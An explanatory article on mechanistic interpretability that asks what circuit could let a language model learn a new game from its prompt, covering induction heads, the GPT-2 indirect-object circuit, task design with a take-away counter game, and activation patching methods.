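# Finding the Circuit That Lets a Language Model Learn a New Task

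## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A large language model can carry out a task given only in the text it receives. For example, a user can type in the rules of an unfamiliar game, or a few rounds of play, and the model goes on to make sensible moves, although its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) do not change. Researchers call this in-context learning. Those who work in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such behaviour by working out which parts of a trained network compute what. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

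In March 2024, in the podcast episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, the host Dwarkesh Patel asked what a reasoning circuit would look like if somebody found one. His guests were Bricken, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models. Bricken said that probably one of the simplest cases was the induction head, a small mechanism that continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Patel objected that this was not reasoning. He said that someone who picks up a new game starts to understand at once how to play it, and that this did not seem like the work of an induction head. He asked what the corresponding circuit would physically be and how big it might be. He presumed that it would run across several layers of the model.

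Bricken replied that there would also be a circuit that turns pixels into internal representations of the objects in the game, and another that learns the physics. Simple circuits with different rules for relating information can, when chained together, produce behaviour that none of them produces alone. He called size "an empirical question" of how big a model has to be to perform the task, which is not quite what Patel had asked. The size of the smallest model that can play the game is an upper limit on the size of the circuit inside it, but the circuit may take up only a small part of that model. A model that reads text has no pixels to decode, so its counterpart to Bricken's first circuit would have to turn a written description into an internal record of the pieces and their positions.

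### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Running the network once to get these scores from a prompt is called a forward pass.

At the start of the forward pass, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds its own result to them, so at any depth the vector at a token position is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. Each token position has its own stream. The stream has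 hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for different layers to store different information at the same time. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, and these are the only components that move information from one token position to another. Each head computes three vectors from the residual stream *x* at every position: a query, a key and a value. One can think of the query as a search term, the key as the label on a position and the value as the contents behind the label. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the head at position *i* then does the following:

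- It takes the dot product of its own query with the key at each position *j* up to and including its own, and turns the results into weights *A*<sub>ij</sub> that add up to one.
- It forms the weighted sum of the values, Σ<sub>j</sub> *A*<sub>ij</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub>.
- It multiplies that sum by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at position *i*.

Queries and keys determine where an attention head gets information, and values and the output matrix determine what information it moves. Elhage and Nanda's group stress that these two choices are separable, so a researcher can study each on its own.

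The second part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, note that people often regard the MLPs as the place where the more abstract processing happens, and that they are the hardest part to interpret. The 2021 framework left them out because its developers had made so little progress in understanding them.

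Depth matters because later layers work on the output of earlier ones. In the first layer, a head's queries and keys depend only on individual tokens and their positions. In the second layer, they can depend on mixtures of information from all the preceding tokens, and Bricken thought people outside the field tend to overlook how rich these mixtures become. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, while GPT-3 has 96 layers.

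### Features, and why single neurons mislead

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Some neurons do stand for one thing, mostly in image models. Most researchers therefore use the feature as their unit of meaning. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers computed during a forward pass) that stands for one recognisable thing. If two features with directions **u** and **w** are active with strengths *a* and *b*, the activation is *a***u** + *b***w**. Each neuron is one coordinate axis of that space, and features need not lie along the axes.

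Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offer an explanation for why they often do not. They trained very small networks to store five features, of differing importance, in two dimensions. When the features were usually present together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because when directions are not at right angles, one active feature looks like a faint trace of others, but this matters little if features are rarely active together. Larger spaces have much more room for superposition, because *n* dimensions hold only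 *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

These were toy networks, and the 2022 paper says it is very unclear how far the result carries over to real ones. Two years later, Bricken took it as almost given that much of the residual stream is in superposition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that single attention heads also serve several unrelated purposes, and concludes that a network does not divide naturally into its architectural parts. A list of the heads and MLPs that take part in a task therefore identifies places in the network, each of which may be doing other work as well.

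The concept of a feature is also imprecise. Bricken defined a feature as a direction in activation space with causal influence on the system, then conceded that this definition was close to a tautology. He also described feature splitting, in which a feature-finding tool with little capacity returns one feature for "bird", while the same tool with more capacity returns separate features for ravens, eagles and sparrows. Patel's question about size therefore can't be answered without specifying a unit, because the number of features in a circuit depends on how finely the tool divides them.

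### What counts as a circuit, and as learning in context

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a fairly exact definition of the word "circuit". It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as heads and neurons, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. In an older usage, from work on image models, the nodes are features rather than components. Both usages are in use today, and a circuit of heads can look very different from a circuit of features for the same task.

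*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) defines in-context learning as the ability to acquire and apply new associations solely from the input, without any update to the weights. In the interview, Douglas described a model that could not translate a particular human language at all until the prompt contained material about it. By his account, it then did better than a human expert who had spent a couple of months on the language. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two things that people measure as in-context learning. One is performance on a specific task that the prompt demonstrates. The other is a model's general tendency to predict later tokens better than earlier ones, which the paper scores by comparing the model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th.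 Learning a new game is an example of the first, but much of the best-known evidence about induction heads concerns the second, because Olsson's team chose that measure.

### The induction head, step by step

A reader guessing the next token after the nonsense prompt *mip tor lan mip* will say *tor*, since *tor* followed *mip* earlier. The mechanism that produces this answer in a language model needs two attention heads in different layers.

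The first head, in the earlier layer, attends from each position to the one just before it and writes information about that previous token into the residual stream. Each position then contains information about both its own token and the one before it.

| Position | Token | Record from the first head | Match with the query *mip*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *mip* | nothing precedes it | no |
| 2 | *tor* | preceded by *mip* | yes |
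| 3 | *lan* | preceded by *tor* | no |
| 4 | *mip* | preceded by *lan* | no |

The second head, in the later layer, is the induction head proper. At position 4, its query comes from the current token, *mip*, while its keys come from the records in the third column rather than from the tokens themselves. The query therefore matches position 2, because *mip* came before it, and not position 1, where the token itself is *mip*. The head attends to *tor* at position 2, and the value from that position carries the token's identity to position 4, which raises the logit of *tor*.

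Patel guessed that this took one layer, and Bricken corrected him. In a single layer, the key at position 2 could depend only on *tor* and its position, not on what came before. The head could find the earlier *mip* but could not use it to find the token that followed. Elhage and colleagues found that models with one layer of attention and no MLPs rely on fixed statistics about which tokens tend to occur together, plus some crude copying of earlier words.

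The two-layer version needs no such statistics and works for any tokens, so the standard test uses a repeated sequence of random tokens. Olsson's team define an induction head as one that, on such a sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. In this narrow sense the head learns something from the prompt, since it could not have learned from training text that *tor* follows *mip*.

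Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, through a looser version of the mechanism that matches similar items as well as identical ones. They had causal evidence for small models, where removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning, but only correlational evidence for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a causal test on somewhat larger models. With their induction heads switched off, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences from context, and a model of 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that induction heads matter for predicting tokens from earlier patterns of tokens, but it is little evidence about learning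 the rules of a game, because token prediction of this kind is where one would most expect a model to need a match-and-copy mechanism.

### A larger circuit, from 2022

Bricken's other example in the interview was the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, which Wang's group published in 2022. The model is tiny and the result old by the standards of 2026, but the result shows what a located circuit of more than two heads looks like. The task is to finish a sentence such as "After Mary and John sat down to lunch, John passed the salt to". The answer is *Mary*, and a simple way to find it is to collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

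The circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes, and three of the classes perform most of the computation. The label "9.6" refers to head 6 in layer 9, with layers counted from zero.

- Duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0) act at the second *John*. They attend to the first *John* and write down that the name is a repeat and where the earlier copy stands.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S is for "subject") act at the last token of the prompt. They fetch that message from the second *John* and use it to change the queries of the heads that follow.
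- Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also act at the last token. They attend to names earlier in the sentence and copy what they attend to, and the altered queries steer them away from *John* and on to *Mary*.

The circuit also includes two induction heads, which have an unexpected role. They detect the repeated name in parallel with the duplicate-token heads, and pass on its location instead of predicting the next word. So knowing that a head is an induction head is not enough to determine what it contributes to a given task.

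The S-inhibition heads mostly carry information about the position of the repeated name. Wang's group measured the model's preference as the logit of *Mary* minus the logit of *John*, which averaged about 3.55. When they reversed only the information about which name was repeated, the difference fell to 1.77. When they reversed only the information about its position, the difference fell to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name.

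The 26 heads make up 18 per cent of the model's 144 and are spread from the first layer to the last, even though the task is easy for a child. Wang's group prefer the figure of 1.1 per cent, which counts each head separately at each token position. Both figures are correct, but the second makes the circuit seem much smaller.

The account is also incomplete. It covers only attention heads. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together made the model unable to do the task, and the team could not say what they contributed. Some heads take over the copying only when the regular ones are disabled. A first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, found heads that behaved in more complicated ways. Sawant and Krejčí call it a basic premise of the field that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. The comparison between two sizes of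 GPT-2 does not refute that, but it gives some reason to check before assuming that a result from one model holds in another.

The task is still a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it in the same small model and reports 79.7 per cent accuracy, while Wang's group reported 99.3 per cent. The gap probably reflects different prompts and scoring, since the older figure measures only how often the model scored *Mary* above *John*.

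The main limitation for Patel's question is that the prompt supplies the names, but the procedure for choosing between them is already in the weights. With a new game, the model has to get the procedure from the prompt.

### Three activities under the name of reasoning

Patel and Bricken partly misunderstood each other because "reasoning" covered several activities. For example, a person watching a few moves of an unfamiliar board game infers a rule when she notices that pieces only land on squares of their own colour. On her turn, she applies the rule when she picks out the squares a piece may move to, and she plans when she chooses the square that will leave her opponent stuck two moves later.

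A model could do any one of these without the others. If the prompt states the rules in words, the model has little to infer. A model might infer the colour rule and play legal moves without planning ahead. The three activities also require different computations. Inference must compare examples at different places in the prompt, application must combine a rule with the current position, and planning must represent positions that have not occurred yet. There is no reason to assume that the same heads and MLPs do all three, and a study that finds the components for one has not necessarily found those for the others.

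An induction head infers a pattern and applies it in a rudimentary way. After seeing *tor* follow *mip* once, it predicts *tor* the next time *mip* appears. It is named by analogy with inductive reasoning, so Bricken's retort to Patel ("what do you call reasoning, right?") was more than an evasion. But the head can only retrieve something already in the prompt.

Patel explained his doubt only by saying that a new game doesn't seem like that kind of thing. The natural reading is that a few moves into any reasonably complex game, the board shows a position that appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has no earlier occurrence to match and no next token to copy. It has to carry over the rule, in a form that no longer depends on the particular pieces and squares in the examples. The looser matching that Olsson's team proposed would help when the new position resembles an old one, but it would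 help less when two positions look alike and the rule treats them differently.

Bricken answered that most intelligence is pattern matching, and that chaining associations in a hierarchy, each built on the ones below, leads from copying a word to something like deduction. Later studies found heads that operate on abstract variables instead of literal tokens, which is some evidence for his view. But in the interview he could describe only two circuits, the induction head and the one for indirect objects. The circuits for objects and for physics were guesses about what somebody would find.

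## Designing a task the model has to learn from the prompt

A researcher trying to locate the circuit that lets a model learn a new task must first choose a task, and a familiar game such as tic-tac-toe is a poor choice. Training text contains plenty of advice on tic-tac-toe, and probably most of its positions, so a model may give the right move because the position appeared in its training data. Tracing the answer back through the layers would then reveal the components that recall a stored answer, not the ones that let a model learn a new game.

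*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes between task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the prompt to identify a task it already knows from training. In task learning, it uses the examples to learn a new mapping from inputs to answers. A few film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" are enough for a model to recognise sentiment classification. It can then label new reviews reasonably well without relying on which label each example review has.

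The difference seems to matter inside the model too. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies the top 3 per cent of attention heads for each ability. On prompts that combine two tasks, according to the paper, each task has its own learning heads, which promote the right label, while the recognition heads track what the tasks are. If that is correct, a study of a familiar task could find real heads and test them properly, but still be studying recognition instead of learning.

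### Ways to make a task new

The cleanest option is a pattern of arbitrary tokens. For example, a prompt can show several triples of nonsense syllables in the form ABA, then leave a triple of new syllables unfinished. The model can't have memorised the answer, but the task is close to matching and copying, so it is a poor substitute for a game.

Another option is to keep familiar material and invent the labels. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, had models sort ordinary sentences under labels such as "foo" and "bar". The models could already tell a complaint from a compliment, so they only had to learn which label went with which class. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) adds that a model can succeed by retrieving the example most similar to the new sentence and repeating its label. The labels also need checking, since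 the 2023 work on recognition and learning found that even "0" was associated with "negative".

A researcher can also take a familiar operation and change its rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this for 11 tasks, including addition in base 9 and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and other models of that time beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did clearly worse than on the ordinary ones. The size of that drop can't be used to predict how models of 2026 would do, but the design is still useful because the two versions of each task share most of their wording and have different answers. Wu's team did not claim that the altered tasks were absent from training data. Base 9 is not a new idea, and a real chess variant allows the swapped set-up.

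An invented game comes closest to what Patel had in mind, but it can easily turn out to be an old game under a new name. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised tic-tac-toe as a contest to collect three numbers from 1 to 9 that add up to 15. This is the same game because the nine numbers fit in a square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15. In a harder disguise, they added 5 to every number. They also turned Nim, in which players remove stones from several piles, into a game of dimming four light bulbs.

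The models wrote out their reasoning, so Rada and Lisý could count how often a summary of it named the hidden game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's summaries named tic-tac-toe 92 per cent of the time in the plain number version and 26 per cent of the time when the numbers were shifted by 5. The model chose an optimal move about 99 per cent of the time in both versions. It therefore did not need to name the game to play it well, but it may have recognised the game without naming it. Rada and Lisý conclude that their disguises do not cleanly separate reasoning from recall. The result is also not evidence about a single forward pass, because the model produced thousands of tokens per move.

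A simpler reason to prefer a changed rule to a disguise is that a disguise doesn't change the right moves, so a model that sees through it can answer correctly with a remembered strategy. A changed rule can make that strategy give the wrong move, and then the model's answer shows whether it relied on the strategy.

### Checking that the prompt did the work

One way to check that a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt is to remove them. Accuracy should fall to chance, then rise as the examples are added back. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, saw this rise in all six models they tested on off-by-one addition, where 1+1=3. They also excluded test questions that had the same answer as any of the examples, so that a model could not succeed by copying. Another check is to shuffle the answers among the examples. Any accuracy that remains comes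 from recognizing the task, because the examples no longer contain a mapping to learn.

If the prompt states a rule in words, the model may fail either because it didn't understand the rule or because it couldn't apply it. To distinguish these cases, Wu and colleagues asked a much easier question about the same rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one, and for chess, where the knights and bishops start.

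The model also has to be good at the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) say in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a circuit study only makes sense for behaviour that a model shows reliably, and they give each model only tasks it can do with reasonable accuracy. This requirement rules out many interesting games, at least for models small enough to analyse.

### The margin

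Accuracy is too coarse a measure for the later stages of the work. Switching off one head may make a model much less sure of the right answer without changing which answer it gives, and accuracy would register nothing. Gao and Gao therefore score each prompt by its margin, which compares the right answer with one chosen rival:

margin = log *P*(right answer) − log *P*(rival answer)

The logarithms are natural, so the margin is measured in nats. A margin of 0 means the model assigns the two answers equal probability, and a negative margin means it assigns the rival a higher probability. At a margin of 2 nats, the right answer is *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely as the rival.

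When each answer is a single token, the margin equals the difference between their logits. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the same total, which cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities. The average logit difference of 3.55 that Wang's group found between *Mary* and *John* is therefore a margin, and corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35.

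The margin ignores every other token. A model could make "2" seven times as likely as "1" while giving both a tiny probability, because "the" is far more likely than either. Checking that the two answers together take up most of the probability helps avoid reading too much into the margin between them.

### Contrast pairs and controls

A contrast pair is two prompts that differ in only one controlled way, which changes the correct answer. Any difference between the two forward passes must then come from that change. The prompts should also have the same number of tokens, because the next stage copies activations from one run into the other, position by position.

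Some of the difference will be unrelated to the task, however, because any change of wording alters the activations. A researcher therefore also needs a control pair, with a similar change that should not affect the answer. Gao and Gao replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class while keeping the original label, and this moved the margin by −2.87 nats on prompts with six examples. Using a different sentence of the same class and length moved it by only +0.08 nats. The model's answer evidently depended on the class of the sentence and hardly at all on its other details.

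The prompts in a set should also be uniform. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box, and looked for a single circuit. They measured each circuit's faithfulness, where a score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, which matched or beat the circuits found on each task alone, even though the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes. The mixed circuit's high scores therefore did not show that it combined two mechanisms.

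Even within one task, a circuit that works for one variant may not work for another. Rai's team compared 136 pairs of variants that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter, and each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs. It seems safer to look for a circuit on one narrow kind of prompt and then check whether it works on others.

### A take-away game

No one appears to have published a circuit for a game that a model learned from its prompt. The following game illustrates how one might set up such a study. Its answers come from arithmetic, not from running a model. The prompt could read: "Two players take turns to remove 1, 2 or 3 counters from a pile. Whoever takes the last counter wins. There are 6 counters. The best move is to take". The model's next token should be the number.

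| Counters | Permitted moves | Taking the last counter | Right move | Counters left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | wins | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | loses | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3 | wins | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | wins | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 4 | wins | 3 | 2 |

From 6 counters, the first player can take 2 and leave 4. The opponent must then leave 3, 2 or 1, and the first player takes them all. Taking 3 from 7 counters or 1 from 5 also leaves 4.

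If taking the last counter loses, a player wins by leaving the opponent exactly one. From 6 counters, the right move is to take 1, which leaves 5. The opponent then leaves 4, 3 or 2, and the first player takes 3, 2 or 1 respectively to leave one counter.

If the permitted moves are 1, 3 or 4, a player facing 5 counters should take 3. That leaves 2, so the opponent can only take 1, and the first player takes the last counter. Taking 1 would now be a mistake, because it leaves 4 and the opponent can take them all at once. Taking 4 also loses, because it leaves 1 for the opponent to take.

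The pair with 5 counters is the most useful one in the table because both answers, 1 and 3, are legal under both rules. A model can't get from one answer to the other by ruling out illegal moves, so it has to work out that the old answer, 1, has become a bad move. With 6 counters, the old answer, 2, is illegal when the moves are 1, 3 or 4, so a model could reject it without looking ahead.

The game with moves of 1, 2 or 3 is also more familiar than the one with 1, 3 or 4. Ferguson's course text *Game Theory* uses the 1, 2 or 3 game as its opening example and solves it backwards to show that a player should always leave a multiple of 4. A model could easily have learned that strategy in training. With 5 counters and moves of 1, 3 or 4, the strategy gives the answer 1, which is legal but loses. The margin of 3 over 1 on that prompt therefore compares the computed answer with the remembered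 one. If a model does well with 1, 2 or 3 but answers 1 here, its good play probably comes from a recall circuit.

A positive margin is weaker evidence, because the version with moves of 1, 3 or 4, though less well known, isn't new. Ferguson solves it too, and the winning strategy is to leave a number that has a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 7. A researcher worried that this solution is already published could draw more sets of moves at random and work out the answers by the same backward method.

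One pair is not enough, because a model might tend to answer "3" whenever the digit 4 appears in the rule, which would give the right answer with 5 counters. With 15 counters, the same change of rule moves the right answer the other way, from 3 to 1. With 19 counters, the right move is 3 under both rules, since it leaves 16, so this is a control pair in which the rule changes but the answer should not. For a change in the number of counters, 5 and 9 make a control pair under the original rule, because the right move from either is 1.

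Ye and colleagues could require answers that had not appeared in the prompt, but that check doesn't work here because the rule itself contains the digits 1, 2 and 3. The same problem arises if the prompt shows sample moves and leaves the model to infer the rule. The samples will soon include every possible answer, so the test has to use a number of counters that does not appear in them.

It is unclear whether a model small enough to study closely can do this in one forward pass. Oh, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, tested models on game positions that each have a single best move. Qwen3-4B, a model of suitable size, found that move 99 per cent of the time in Nim but only 42 per cent in Fibonacci Nim, where the permitted moves depend on the opponent's last one. But the prompts encouraged the model to reason in writing before it moved,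 so accuracy could be much lower when the answer has to be the next token. A researcher would have to measure that first.

### The jobs a circuit would have to do

To answer the prompt about 5 counters and moves of 1, 3 or 4 by working it out, a model has to do several things before it produces the token "3":

- It reads the rule, meaning both the permitted moves and whether the last counter wins or loses.
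- It holds the state of the game, which here is just the number 5.
- It lists the legal moves. All three are legal with 5 counters, but 4 would not be with only 3 left.
- It evaluates each move by what the opponent could do next.
- It chooses the move with the best outcome and raises the logit of that number.

The prompt pairs test different parts of the task. Changing 6 to 7 alters only the state, while changing "wins" to "loses" alters how the model should evaluate the moves but not the list of moves. Replacing 1, 2 or 3 with 1, 3 or 4 alters the list, and also the evaluation because the opponent gets the new moves too. A simple question in the style of Wu's team, such as whether a player may take 4 counters, would show whether the model had processed the rule at all.

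A model may not divide the work in this way. If it has memorised the strategy for taking 1, 2 or 3 counters, it needs only the remainder when the number of counters is divided by 4, which is the right move whenever it isn't 0. Such a model would never list or evaluate moves, so a researcher looking for components that do so wouldn't find any.

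## Locating the layers and token positions that matter

The two prompts in a contrast pair produce different answers, so the model must turn the difference in wording into a difference in answer somewhere between the changed word and the final token. Activation patching is the usual way to find where this happens. It involves copying an internal activation from one run into the other and measuring how much the answer changes.

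### Activation patching

Call the two prompts A and B. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on prompt A and save its activations.
2. Run it on prompt B and record the logits of the two answers.
3. Run it on prompt B again, but at one layer and one token position, replace the activation with the one saved from A. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Record the two logits again.
5. Repeat for the other layers and positions, and average the results over many pairs.

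The causal mediation score of the patched activation is the change in the difference between the two logits:

score = (logit of A's answer − logit of B's answer) after patching − (the same difference) before patching

Suppose that on prompt B, the logits are 3 for A's answer and 7 for B's. After the patch, they are 6 and 5. The logit difference rises from 3 − 7 = −4 to 6 − 5 = 1, so the score is 1 − (−4) = 5. The patch takes A's answer from about 1/55 as likely as B's to about 2.7 times as likely.

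Whether 5 is a lot depends on the gap between the two unpatched runs. If the difference on prompt A is 4, the gap is 8, and this one activation accounts for 5/8 of it. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, scale their scores for whole circuits in the same way, and warn that a small gap can inflate the result.

Researchers often begin by patching the entire residual stream at one position. Positions before the changed word need no patching, because a token can't attend to later tokens, so their activations are the same in both runs. Two other patches will always have a large effect. If only one token differs, patching it before the first layer turns prompt B into prompt A, and patching the last position after the last layer copies over the finished answer. The useful information comes from the layers in between. As depth increases,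 the effect fades at the changed word and grows at the last position, sometimes passing through other tokens on the way. The layers to examine are those where this shift happens.

A large effect in the residual stream shows that the information is present at that position and depth, but an earlier layer may have put it there. To find the components responsible, a researcher patches the output of one attention head or one MLP at a time.

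The direction of the patch also matters. If the model needs two heads to reach an answer, spoiling either one removes the answer, but repairing one of two spoiled heads doesn't restore it. If either head is enough, spoiling one doesn't change the answer, and repairing one of two spoiled heads restores it. Studies that patch in opposite directions can therefore find different heads in the same model.

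### Other ways to search

Patching can be slow. For a 40-token prompt and a 36-layer model, testing the residual stream at every layer and position takes 1,440 forward passes per prompt pair. With 32 heads in each layer, testing every head at every position takes 46,080. Most alternatives need less compute.

| Method | What the researcher does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copies an activation from the other run | One forward pass per activation tested |
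| Zero ablation | Sets a component's output to zero | One forward pass per component, with no second prompt |
| Mean ablation | Replaces the output with its average over many prompts | The same, plus the runs needed for the average |
| Gradient approximation | Estimates the effect of every patch at once | Two forward passes and one backward pass, or a few more |
| Logit lens | Converts the residual stream at a middle layer directly into logits | One forward pass |

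Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. A head that does the same necessary job on both will score zero. Ablation can find such a head, but it doesn't show what information the head carries.

Zero ablation can also exaggerate a head's importance. Later layers may depend on the head to add roughly the same vector every time, and without it they receive input unlike any in training. The model can then fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation keeps the constant part, but it also keeps any task information shared by all the prompts in the average. If they all allow moves of 1, 2 or 3, for example, the average still contains that rule. Both kinds of ablation can also make a head look unimportant because another head takes over its function, as Wang's group found in GPT-2 small.

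The gradient method uses calculus to predict what patching would do. It multiplies the difference between the two saved activations by the gradient, which measures how much the logit difference would change if the activation changed very slightly:

estimated score ≈ (activation on A − activation on B) · gradient of the logit difference

Gradient estimates work poorly when the effect of a small change doesn't predict the effect of a large one. For example, if a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a tiny change to its query has little effect and the gradient is close to zero, but replacing the whole query could move its attention elsewhere. Kisako and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging gradients over several steps between the two inputs.

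They used the method on ten tasks in five models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The models used different circuits to calculate an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 and to spell it out in words, but similar circuits to calculate with digits and with number words. The circuit seems to depend more on what the model has to compute than on the tokens it reads.

A model produces its logits by multiplying the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has a row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a readable ranking of tokens. It assumes that all layers represent information in the same way, which is a poor assumption early in the model. A variant called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer to match the model's final output, but it often shows the final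 answer at layers where the model is still computing an intermediate result.

Reading an activation also can't show whether the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish. The word "Spanish" showed up in the middle layers whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. When they replaced this representation with "French", the model named the wrong language in the first task but still wrote fluent Spanish in the second.

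### From a rule in the prompt to an answer

The clearest sequence of steps found by patching comes from a small logic problem. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) gave models two rules, such as "P or Q implies R" and "S implies T", and the facts that P is true, Q is false and S is true. They then asked for the truth value of R or of T. The prompt also contained a few worked examples that gave a short proof before the answer, so the model's first token had to name the fact that settles the question, which is P for a question about R and S for a question about T. Changing one letter in the question therefore changes the correct first token, and the model has to find the rule and the fact before it writes anything.

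In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 42 layers, the group found 13 attention heads in four families:

- Rule-locating heads, in layers 19 to 23, attend from the letter in the question to the rule that ends with that letter. The main one puts more than 85 per cent of its attention there.
- Rule-moving heads, in layers 20 to 24, carry the result from the question to the last token of the prompt.
- Fact-processing heads, in layers 24 to 26, attend from the last token to the relevant fact.
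- Decision heads, in layers 28 and 30, attend to the letter the model should write. The main one puts about 80 per cent of its attention on that single token.

Hong's group distinguished these roles by patching queries, keys and values separately. For the main rule-moving head, patching the value changed the answer but patching the query or key did not, so the head attends to the same position in both prompts and copies whatever information is there. To test the rule-locating heads, the group swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the right answer unchanged. Copying only the keys from the swapped prompt weakened the model's preference for the right answer, because the keys now marked each rule's position with the other rule's label.

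The researchers then let only the 13 heads run normally on the original question and fixed all the other heads at their values from the altered question. The model kept 94 per cent of its original logit difference. Without the fact-processing heads it kept 17 per cent, and without any one of the other families of heads it gave the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one.

This is strong evidence, but only about the part of the computation that depends on the question. The rules and facts come before the question, so their activations are identical in both runs and these patches can't show how the model first processes them. The group also found that individual MLPs after the first mostly had very small effects, but such MLPs can still matter together, as the indirect-object task showed.

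Gemma-2-27B has the same four families of heads, but some of its fact-processing heads influence the output directly instead of through the decision heads. It also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or" in the rules, and patching them affects the output when the prompts differ in that word. Three-layer models that the group trained only on this problem solved it almost perfectly without this division into families. They had part of the answer by the second layer, before combining the remaining information. A transformer can therefore solve the problem without following Gemma's sequence.

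In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) found a similar order in models that write out a longer deduction. They looked at the tokens where the model chooses which known fact to use, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply. The rest was mostly predictable syntax. For each choice, they changed a fact or a rule in the prompt. Patching at the changed text identified heads that read the information, and patching at the token just before the choice identified heads that act on it.

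In one contrast pair, the task is close to learning a procedure from the prompt. The worked examples in one version show a breadth-first search of the possible deductions, which follows all the branches one step at a time, while those in the other show a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end. The correct next fact therefore depends on which search order the examples show.

In all four models the group tested, the reading heads were in earlier layers than the heads that made the choices. Among the heads that made the choices, those that matched rules to known facts came first, then those that followed the search order, then those that selected the fact and the rule. The group also used path patching, which changes one head's output and lets the change reach the answer only through one later head. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, they found that information passed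 from heads in layers 10 to 12 to heads in layers 17 to 30.

Setting about 3 per cent of the heads to zero reduced the accuracy of the reasoning steps almost to nothing, while zeroing the same share of random heads did much less damage. But two details weaken the case for a dedicated deduction circuit. Llama got only about half of the steps right before any ablation, and Qwen3-8B about 65 per cent, so the models had only partly mastered the task. Nguyen and colleagues describe the loss on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, as slight, but they also report that removing all these heads hurt performance on it substantially more than removing random ones, so the heads evidently have other functions too.

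### Intermediate results in the middle layers

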